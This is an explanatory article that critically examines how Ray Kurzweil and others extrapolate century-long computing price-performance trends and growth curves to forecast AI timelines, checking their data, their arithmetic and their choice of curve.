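# Extrapolating Long-Run Technology and Life-Expectancy Trends into AI Timelines

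## What the method is and where it came from

Long-run trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting when artificial intelligence will reach a given level. The forecaster fits a curve to several decades or more of data, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, and extends the curve until it reaches a level that represents human ability. The data can also be historical milestones, life expectancy, or world economic output. The best-known user of the method is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built reading machines and speech-recognition software before he became famous for his forecasts.

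Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended a curve of computing power per dollar and concluded that $1,000 would buy the processing capacity of one human brain around 2023. The essay closes by advising readers to look after their health. Kurzweil writes that human life span is "another one of those exponential trends" and that most of his readers would probably live to see the effects of such machines.

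A forecast of this kind takes five steps, and the essay goes through all of them.

1. Measure something over time. Kurzweil collected 49 calculators and computers, going back to the machines of the 1890 US census, and worked out how much speed each one offered per $1,000 in constant dollars. This ratio is the machine's price-performance.
2. Fit a curve to the measurements. His points bent upward even on a scale where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, so he chose a formula in which the growth rate itself grows.
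3. Extend the curve past the last measurement. He ran the same formula through the twenty-first century.
4. Choose a threshold, the level that will count as human. He settled on 20 million billion calculations per second for one brain.
5. Read off the date at which the curve crosses the threshold.

Anyone can check the measurements and the fit against the historical record, but the extension depends on the continuity assumption, which is that the process behind the past trend will keep working in the same way. The threshold comes from outside the curve, because the history of computers doesn't show how much computing a mind needs.

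The same curve therefore gives a different date for each threshold. The 2001 essay also projects that a brain's worth of computing will cost one cent around 2037, and that the capacity of the whole human race will cost $1,000 around 2049. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the two dates now associated with him, 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in conversation and 2045 for what he calls the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, traces the second date to a multiplication. By the mid-2040s, in Kurzweil's projection, $1,000 buys about as much computing as all living human brains perform, and the world spends at least a trillion dollars a year on computers. That is a billion times $1,000, so the computers bought in one year would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains.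 If Kurzweil had chosen a multiple of a thousand, or of one, the date would have been years earlier.

He writes that hardware is necessary but not sufficient for a mind, and he expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. His forecast for 2029 covers hardware and software together. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes him as saying that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". That is close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the cognitive work humans can do. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level such as this one, ideally given as a probability distribution rather than a single year.

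### Reading a growth curve

Suppose $1,000 buys 1 million calculations per second in some year and 32 million ten years later. Since 32 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, the quantity has doubled five times, and its doubling time is two years. In general, if a quantity grows from A to B in t years,

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(B/A).

On an ordinary chart, the rise from 16 million to 32 million in the last two years of the example takes up half the height, and the early years lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 2 million is as tall as the step from 16 to 32 million, and the points fall on a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. Reaching a threshold of 1 billion takes about five more doublings, or ten more years. If the right threshold is ten times higher, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, or less than seven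 years, so forecasters who trust their curve need only a rough estimate of the threshold.

Four curves are common in this field. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year, which is the straight line in the example. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially, so the line curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level of the quantity, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

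"Singularity" is a mathematical term for a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Only the hyperbolic curve has one. Kurzweil acknowledges that his own curve, a double exponential, stays finite at every date. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a period of technological change so fast and deep that it alters human life irreversibly. He also says that technology is now reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but an exponential has no such point. The bend on an ordinary chart moves when the axis is rescaled, and it disappears on a logarithmic chart.

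### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil justifies extending his curves with a mechanism he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand, and later designed on computers and assembled in automated factories. Better tools speed up improvement, and growth is exponential because innovators try to multiply performance rather than add to it. In a second feedback loop, as computing gets cheaper, industry finds more uses for it and spends more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil notes that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

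He grants that no single technology grows exponentially forever. He treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an S-curve, and he expected it to end by 2019. But he counts chips as only the fifth "paradigm", or way of building computers, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In his account, another paradigm took over each time one neared its limits, and the successive S-curves added up to a continuing exponential. He proposed three-dimensional circuits as the sixth.

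An obvious objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. Kurzweil raises the rabbit example himself. He replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on the constant variety of human ingenuity and market conditions, which do not run out in the same way. He expects limits on matter and energy to matter in a couple of centuries, not in this one. This is a fair answer about resources, but a weaker one about the transition between paradigms. Engineers have found a successor four times, which is weak evidence that the next one will arrive before the old technology stalls rather than twenty years afterwards. Kurzweil argues that competition rewards whoever finds the next paradigm, but that only gives firms a reason to look for it and doesn't show that they will find it in time.

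Most people, he argues, ignore all of this because they hold an "intuitive linear" view. They assume the current pace of change will last, since any short stretch of an exponential looks straight. He wants them to take a "historical exponential" view, which extends the acceleration instead. His favourite example is the human genome. In 1990, he writes, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and many thought a fifteen-year plan to finish was hopeless. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubles every year, however, the total after seven years is 127 ten-thousandths, just over 1 percent, and the work ends in year fourteen. The real project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

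The case shows how badly linear intuition can fail, but Kurzweil chose it knowing how it had turned out, so it does not show that exponential intuition is safer in general. Exponential intuition would have been wrong about airliners, for example, which fly no faster today than they did in 1990.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most repeated number comes from applying the exponential view to progress as a whole. He says the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, with the first 100 years' worth taking only 25 calendar years.

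The sum is easy to check. If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it stands at 2^(T/10) after T years, and adding it up over those years gives

progress = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) ≈ 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1).

Over a full century, this comes to 14.4 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress. The first 100 years' worth takes 30 years. Kurzweil's total is a third too high, and his estimate of the time needed for the first 100 years' worth is five years too short.

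He adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which moves both numbers closer to his figures but cannot make both match at once. In *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a message to an internet mailing list, Fehlinger (2000) worked backwards to an exponential that gives roughly 20,000 years of progress by 2100. Its doubling time is 9.6 years, and it takes 29 years to produce the first century's worth of progress. Producing that much in 25 years would require a fixed doubling time of about 7.4 years, which would yield more than 120,000 years of progress by 2100. A doubling time that starts at ten years and shrinks fast enough to meet the 25-year mark would overshoot by even more.

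A cruder sum, which counts every decade at the rate reached by its end, does produce both figures. The century comes to 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, a total of 20,460 years, and the first two and a half decades come to 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The same counting gives 20 years for the whole twentieth century, the figure in the 2005 book (the 2001 essay has 25). It also gives about 10,000 years for the next 90, the figure that Long Now (2005), a foundation devoted to long-term thinking, recorded from one of Kurzweil's talks. It is a guess that he counted this way. If he did, the gap between 14,800 and 20,000 comes from rounding up each decade's rate, not from a second level of acceleration.

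The ratio between centuries is the same under either method. With a ten-year doubling time, each century contains 1,024 times as much progress as the one before, and half of a century's progress falls in its last decade.

Critics have challenged the number on several grounds, not always fairly. Kurzweil's 2005 book says that the world will make another 20 years of progress in 14 years and then the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on, until after fifteen rounds a step takes about seven hours. He calls this result absurd, and it is, but it doesn't follow from Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Under that assumption, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they shrink more and more slowly. A series that starts at 14 years and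 halves forever adds up to 28 years, so, counting from 2000, progress would become infinite in 2028. That is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil does not claim, although his wording is easy to misread that way.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, instead challenges the premise that progress doubles every ten years. That rate means growth of about 7 percent a year, and it implies that the decade from 1992 to 2002 contained as much progress as the million years before it. The post calls this impossible on any reasonable definition of progress, whether as knowledge, understanding or well-being. The arithmetic is right, because under exponential growth the latest doubling period always adds as much as all earlier periods combined. Kurzweil would find it hard to reject this implication, since he credited the entire twentieth century with only 20 or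 25 years' worth of progress at the rate reached by 2000.

The deeper problem is that nobody has a unit for progress. Fehlinger shows this by moving the starting point back to 1956, when Robert Heinlein wrote *The Door Into Summer*, a novel that imagined household robots by about 1970. On Fehlinger's curve, the world had made some 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate by 2000, but shops still did not sell such robots. Since the figure can be that large without the expected technology arriving, it is no basis for predicting a date. Two people can at least measure calculations per second per dollar separately and compare their results, and Kurzweil bases his dates for AI on the curve for that measure.

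### Where the idea came from

Kurzweil took much of the vocabulary from earlier writers, and his 2005 book traces this history. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly remarked that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Gordon Moore of Intel supplied the most famous curve, the growth in transistors per chip, and by the mid-1970s he put the doubling time at 24 months. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the progress of robotics to argue that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. Vernor Vinge, a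 mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote of a "technological singularity" in a 1983 magazine article and again in a paper for a NASA-organised symposium in 1993. Kurzweil set out his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Good's argument requires only one sufficiently able machine and gives no date for it. Kurzweil uses Moore's curve, which does not itself measure intelligence, to set the date, and he expects self-improving machines to keep the curve rising once human engineers can no longer sustain it unaided. His two famous dates are therefore linked. If machines have not reached human level by the 2030s, the process he expects to carry the trend to 2045 will be missing.

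Kurzweil added welfare curves to the computing curves because the law is meant to cover much more than computing. He charts DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, miniaturisation and the number of internet hosts, then output per worker, the size of the economy and the length of human life. If all of these accelerate together, the computing trend looks less like a lucky run in one industry. Longer lives also give readers a personal stake, because a forecast for the middle of the century matters more to people who expect to be alive then. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) again places the promise of longer lives directly after the promises about machines.

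Kurzweil soon ran into difficulty with the economic curve. In January 2001 he argued that share prices would triple if investors replaced their linear outlook with an exponential one. Four years later he wrote that the stock-market boom of 1997 to 2000 had gone far beyond what even exponential growth could justify.

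## Building a century-long series of computing performance

A forecaster who wants a century of data on computing has to compare machines that did different jobs. The tabulator that counted the 1890 US census could add to a running total but could not subtract, while an AI chip of 2025 mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. The forecaster must find a unit that covers both, decide which machines to include, and express their prices in the same money, and each of these choices can change the trend.

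### Forty-nine famous machines

Kurzweil's series contains 49 "famous calculators and computers" spanning all five of his hardware paradigms. They include a relay-based British codebreaking machine, the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor computers used in the first space launches, and the personal computer on which he dictated his essay. He estimates that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about once a year by 2000.

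Fame is an odd way to pick a sample of machines. Some became famous because they were unusually fast, which shows the best that engineers could do, and others because they sold well, which shows what people bought.

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and got much the same shape. He found a thousandfold gain over manual methods from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and faster growth after that. This supports Kurzweil less than an independent dataset would, because the two share data. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the source list for the chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, includes Moravec's figures alongside web chronologies, online museums and popular histories.

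### From the clerk to the microprocessor

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) went back further and documented each step. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 devices and gave a score of 1 to manual calculation, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. He based clerks' speed partly on a 1909 booklet by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk needed nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. For early machines that could not multiply, he assumed the operator added repeatedly.

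Later machines need a broader measure than addition time. One that Nordhaus used, which Moravec had devised, is

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

The numerator is an estimate of how much information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk, that average is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or about 16 seconds. For machines from the 1940s to the 1970s, Nordhaus also had a formula that counts input and output time. For recent computers, he also had benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers time on each machine.

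To join two such measures, Nordhaus needed machines with a score on both. Engineers conventionally rate the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s, at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). On Nordhaus's scale it is about 150 million times as powerful as manual calculation, so a computer rated at 10 MIPS scores about 1.5 billion.

Small errors at each splice could multiply into a large one, so Nordhaus compared the two ends of the chain directly. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion times on the chained index. A 15 percent gap is negligible on that scale, although the test covers only arithmetic that a clerk could also do. Benchmarks for more varied work agree less. Nordhaus compared two of them on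 the same 30 personal computers over the same eleven months of 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar grew 38 percent a year on one and 24 percent on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference.

The table shows the doubling times in the three series. Those for Moravec and Nordhaus follow from the growth they report.

| Period | Kurzweil | Moravec | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early twentieth century | 3 years (1910–1950) | 4 years (1900–1940) | almost no growth (to 1945) |
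| Mid-century | 2 years (1950–1966) | 2 years (1940–1980) | 1.9 years (1945–1980) |
| End of the century | about 1 year | about 1 year | 1.1 years (after 1980) |

The series agree closely after World War II but differ widely before it. Moravec finds a thousandfold gain before the war, while Nordhaus finds perhaps a tenfold gain from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would multiply price-performance by 10,000, but Nordhaus's fitted rates multiply it by about 12 over the same period. His statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, when electronic computers were replacing mechanical calculators.

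Nordhaus may be wrong about the early years. He warns that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, and he found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940. But his disagreement with Kurzweil affects the shape of the whole curve. Kurzweil's double exponential speeds up steadily through the century, while Nordhaus's series speeds up in jumps, one in the mid-1940s and another around 1985. Between 1975 and 1985, its doubling time rose to more than three years.

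### Which speed, and whose dollar?

Speed and speed per dollar can grow at quite different rates. The median machine in Nordhaus's sample was only twice as fast in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but a unit of computing cost about a twelfth as much. This is probably because small, cheap computers had entered the sample.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calls the period from 1960 to 1990 "the long stall" for AI. Computers kept improving, but researchers kept moving to cheaper ones, from $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s to $10,000 workstations later in the decade and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. The falling budget per machine offset the gains in efficiency, so price-performance would have been a poor guide to the computing available to an AI program in those years. It is also a poor guide now, because developers have instead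 been spending far more on each training run.

The measured trend also depends on whether a series tracks record machines or typical ones. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with an extended version of Kurzweil's chart, describes each dot as the frontier of price-performance in its day, while Nordhaus's figures for each decade are medians. For graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports that speed per dollar doubles every 2.95 years among the top GPUs of the day and every 2.07 years among the models that machine-learning researchers typically used. Over a decade, speed per dollar grows tenfold at the first rate and 28-fold at the second.

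The choice of price index has a fairly small effect on the long-run trend. Nordhaus finds that between manual calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006, computing became 7 trillion times cheaper relative to prices in general and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. That tenfold gap is just over three doublings out of more than forty. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices, because no index exists for AI goods and consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought.

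What the price covers can matter more. In late 2005, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drive, ports, software, case and assembly. A series that switched from whole computers to processors alone would jump by a factor of almost four at that point, with no change in the technology.

A simple rule converts any such jump into years. If a change of unit multiplies the whole curve by k, the date at which it crosses a threshold moves by

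doubling time × log₂ k.

Kurzweil made such a change himself. For his points from 2000 on, he assumes the calculations of a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells. He considers these at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, particularly on partly analog circuits built for the purpose, and equates this saving with about six years of progress. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, which take 6.6 years if the doubling time is one year, as he believed, but more than eleven years if it is 1.7 years.

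He disclosed the assumption, which is reasonable if a mind requires neural networks. But his published formula has no hundredfold step at 2000, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving his dates include.

### Counting transistors

A forecaster can avoid prices and benchmarks by counting transistors, as Moore's law does, but the law's meaning has changed several times. Moore's 1965 article covered the chips with the lowest cost per component. Those chips had about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and he expected 65,000 by 1975 if the number kept doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips that anyone could make, and forecast a doubling every two years. Tuomi reports in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people were quoting a doubling time of 18 months by the 1980s, and that in the 1990s they applied that figure to computing power at a fixed cost. Even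 Nordhaus gives 18 months as Moore's own revised forecast.

Tuomi argues that this looseness helped the law survive, because its supporters could choose data that fit it. One of his examples is Moore's 1975 review of his own forecast. The latest chip on Moore's chart held 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, which may be fair if each bit needs two. But he then calculated as if it had 64,000, almost exactly what he had predicted ten years earlier.

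Over decades, doubling every 18 months produces much more growth than doubling every two years. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count therefore doubled every 2.05 years on average, close to Moore's revised rate. Had it doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors.

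Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because the parts of a transistor would by then be only a few atoms wide. Whether it did end depends on whether one counts transistors per chip or per piece of silicon. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, put 54 billion transistors on its A100 in 2020 and 208 billion on its B200 in 2024, which is close to a doubling every two years. But the B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon with about 104 billion transistors each. The count per piece, which is the original measure of progress, therefore grew at a rate that doubles it in slightly more than four years, about half the old pace.

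*Trends in Computing (2011)*, a personal page that tracks the prices of ordinary computer parts (Blok, 2011), has data up to 2021 and also reports a dramatic slowdown by then. Specialised chips have done better, and Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains in AI hardware partly to rising transistor counts and partly to designs that suit AI work. Such designs speed up AI without doing much for other programs, so a series that moves from general-purpose computers to AI chips also moves to a narrower range of tasks.

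### AI chips since 2023

The most complete current figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing, money and data behind AI. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated dashboard, still gives 1.7 years. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

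Nordhaus's average of 45 percent a year since 1945 is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to 57 percent in ordinary terms, or a doubling every year and a half. AI chips, at 49 percent a year, have improved slightly more slowly than computers did over the six decades to 2006, and much more slowly than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil expected to keep accelerating. Three years is a short record, though, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, which implies a doubling time of twelve years, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation.

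A chart of record chips would not have shown the jump in average cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, was already in the data for the third quarter of 2024. No chip beat it through the end of 2025, while the average more than doubled. Part of the gap between the record and the average comes from how Epoch estimates prices. Google doesn't sell this chip, so Epoch uses what Google pays to have it made, whereas the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit margin.

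Numerical precision complicates the comparison further. A chip can represent each number with 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Our World in Data uses 32 bits throughout, which makes old and new chips comparable but understates the speed of modern AI training, since developers now typically use shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Neither series includes the computation saved when a developer finds that a model works just as well with shorter numbers.

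The choice of unit affects when a forecast threshold is reached. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought an average of about 1.4 million billion bit-operations per second. If each bit-operation counts as a calculation, the hardware fell short of Kurzweil's threshold by a factor of 14. If a calculation means an operation on a 16-bit number, it fell short by a factor of about 230. The second definition delays the date of reaching the threshold by four doublings, or almost seven years at the current pace.

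All these figures use purchase prices. Our World in Data leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and Epoch AI prices the chip module without the server around it. Someone who rents computing by the hour pays for all of that, plus the owner's profit. Nordhaus came closer to a rental price. He charged each machine 10 percent a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, spread the total over 2,000 hours of use, and added an estimate of operating costs. Before operating costs, a $1,000 computer would therefore cost $200 in its first year, or ten cents an hour.

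Fixed percentages like these change the height of the curve but not its slope. If electricity and buildings get cheaper more slowly than chips, or if owners raise their margins when demand is strong, the price of renting computing falls more slowly than a purchase-price curve implies.

### Technologies without a chart

Computing is also an extreme case, which makes it a poor basis for generalising about technology. Nordhaus writes that its productivity gains are far larger than those of any other good or service in the historical record. Relative to wages, electricity became 6 percent cheaper a year in the half-century after its introduction, while computing became 47 percent cheaper a year in the six decades after the Second World War.

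Forecasters rarely chart a technology that barely improved, because there is nothing to extrapolate. The same selection happens among measures of computing. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second. The median in Nordhaus's sample grew by about a third a year between the 1990s and the early 2000s, when it reached 1.8 GHz. Another twenty years at that rate would have taken it past 450 GHz, but clock speeds stalled. Today's AI chips run at lower clock speeds than the 3 GHz Intel processor that Nordhaus priced in 2005, but they are faster because they do many more calculations at once.

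Few people now use clock speed to forecast anything. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, notes that Kurzweil tends to emphasise price-performance, and finds that computations per dollar had stayed exponential up to the time of writing. MIRI considers this emphasis reasonable because most people care about how much computing they can buy, not how a processor works. But the choice looks better in hindsight, since a forecaster who drops each measure as it stalls can always point to another that is still exponential.

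A reader can check whether the forecaster chose the measure or the machines to fit the trend. It is reassuring if the forecaster used the same measure in work that predates the latest data, and worrying if the unit changes just where growth would otherwise have slowed. A list of the machines left out, with reasons, is more useful than a high correlation among those that remain. The reader can also chart a closely related technology for comparison, such as memory speed beside processor speed, or batteries beside solar panels. The fairest check is a large set of technologies that someone else assembled for another purpose. Researchers have price histories for 66 technologies, but inclusion requires years of recorded prices, which excludes most technologies that failed early.

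## Choosing the shape of the curve

With a series in hand, the forecaster needs a formula to continue it. The usual candidates follow from one equation for the growth of a quantity V, such as computing speed per dollar:

dV/dt = c × V^(1+b).

The left side is the amount V gains per year. Dividing both sides by V gives the growth rate, c × V^b, so the exponent b determines how strongly growth speeds up as V rises.

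### Four curves from one equation

If b is zero, the growth rate is always c. The solution is the exponential, V = V₀ × e^(ct), where V₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718.

If b is above zero, growth feeds on itself, and the solution is the hyperbola:

V = V₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−1/b), where T = 1 / (b × starting growth rate).

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and V goes to infinity. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, which is 50 percent less time at b = 1 and 7 percent less at b = 0.1. In both cases infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so weaker feedback postpones the infinity but doesn't remove it. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent 1 + b as (n+1)/n and finds that V becomes infinite at t = n in his units.

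For a logistic curve, take the exponential and multiply its growth rate by (1 − V/K), where K is the ceiling. The solution is

V = K / (1 + (K/V₀ − 1) × e^(−ct)).

The growth rate of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the level of V. That rate can also be written as a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of V, a form very close to the hyperbolas. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that a growth rate of 1 + log V gives a double exponential, while squaring the logarithm is enough to make V infinite at a finite date.

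How much the choice of curve matters in practice depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 88 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and that figure was doubling every 1.7 years. The table extends each curve from that level and growth rate to two of Kurzweil's thresholds, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and 2 × 10^26 for the human race.

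| Curve | One brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2039 | 2095 |
| Double exponential, with the growth rate itself growing 1.2 percent a year | 2038 | 2076 |
| Hyperbola, b = 0.1 | 2036 | 2049 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling 1,000 times the 2025 level | 2039 | never |

Matching one human brain would take about eight more doublings, and the curves' predicted dates for it differ by three years. Matching the whole human race would take 41 doublings, and the predicted dates range from 2049 to never. Forecasts for the 2030s therefore depend mostly on measuring current growth well, while the choice of formula largely determines forecasts for the second half of the century.

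The hyperbola in the table reaches infinite computing power per $1,000 in 2050, which nobody expects to happen. Kurzweil rejects hyperbolas because of such infinities. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, reply that he takes the infinity too literally. They argue that if a hyperbola fits the past, the process has to change before the end date, so the fit is a warning that the trend cannot last. Sandberg makes the same point with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but are useful away from them. A hyperbola can therefore still be used to describe past data, but the infinity is a good reason not to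 extend it close to T.

### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil tried to derive his curve from a mechanism. He assumed that computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = a × W, where a is a constant, which is the growth equation with b = 0 and produces ordinary exponential growth.

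He calls the first assumption conservative, since innovations often multiply each other's effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models this by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge. If a fixed number of unaided humans produce knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, V follows a hyperbola with b = 1.

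Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But the infinity remained when he weakened the link to V = W², where he would not have expected it, and disappeared only at V = W. If V = W^p and computers do the work, the growth equation for V has b = 1 − 1/p, which is above zero for every p above 1. Kurzweil's conservative assumption, p = 1, is the borderline case. His model avoids infinity because of that choice, and he offers no measurement to support it.

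An exponential was not enough for him, since his data bent upward on a logarithmic scale. He therefore added N, the amount the world spends on computing, and let it grow exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V. The 2001 essay gives the result as

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t),

where the four Cs are constants, and calls it a double exponential. It isn't one. A power of a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), an exponential of t squared. The growth rate of such a curve rises by a fixed amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by a fixed percentage.

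His equations do lead to a double exponential if one solves them correctly. Let N grow at rate k, and collect the other constants into a. Then

dW/dt = a × e^(kt) × W.

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate is a × e^(kt), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from 0 to t gives the logarithm of W/W₀, so

W = W₀ × exp[(a/k) × (e^(kt) − 1)],

where exp[x] means e^x. Kurzweil has the right form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, though Sandberg, summarising the 2001 model, repeats the exponential of t². The slip did no harm to the forecasts, because Kurzweil read his dates off a separate formula that he had fitted to data.

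Sandberg raises a more serious problem by asking why spending, N, should grow at its own steady rate instead of responding to W. Kurzweil himself says that cheaper computing attracts more investment. If N rises with W at all, the curve becomes a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects that kind of curve, but he gets a double exponential only by leaving the feedback he describes out of his equations.

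The model also gets the size of the effect wrong. It makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to N, the amount spent on computing. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or 1.2 percent a year, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold. But the computer industry has grown far more than that since the 1940s alone. Sharply diminishing returns to research spending could explain the gap, but Kurzweil's equations don't include them. The derivation therefore gives little support to the fitted curve, which has to be justified by the data.

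### The fitted formula

For the twentieth century Kurzweil fits

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In 1900 the power of 3.4 is 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. In 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the exponent.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5, or one every 28 hours | 4.1 years |
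| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 10^17 | 0.9 years |

The formula agrees with the doubling times he reports, averaging 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and two years from 1950 to 1966. It also reproduces the dates in his essay to within a year. His 2005 appendix halves the threshold for one brain to 10^16 but keeps the date of 2023. This is consistent, because a factor of two at that height on the curve changes the date by less than a year.

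Other researchers have confirmed the upward bend but not the formula. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took six long series covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured with and without accounting for cost. They kept only the record performances and fitted four curves to each series. They could reject the plain exponential in all six, but could not choose among the hyperbola, the double exponential and an exponential whose rate changes once.

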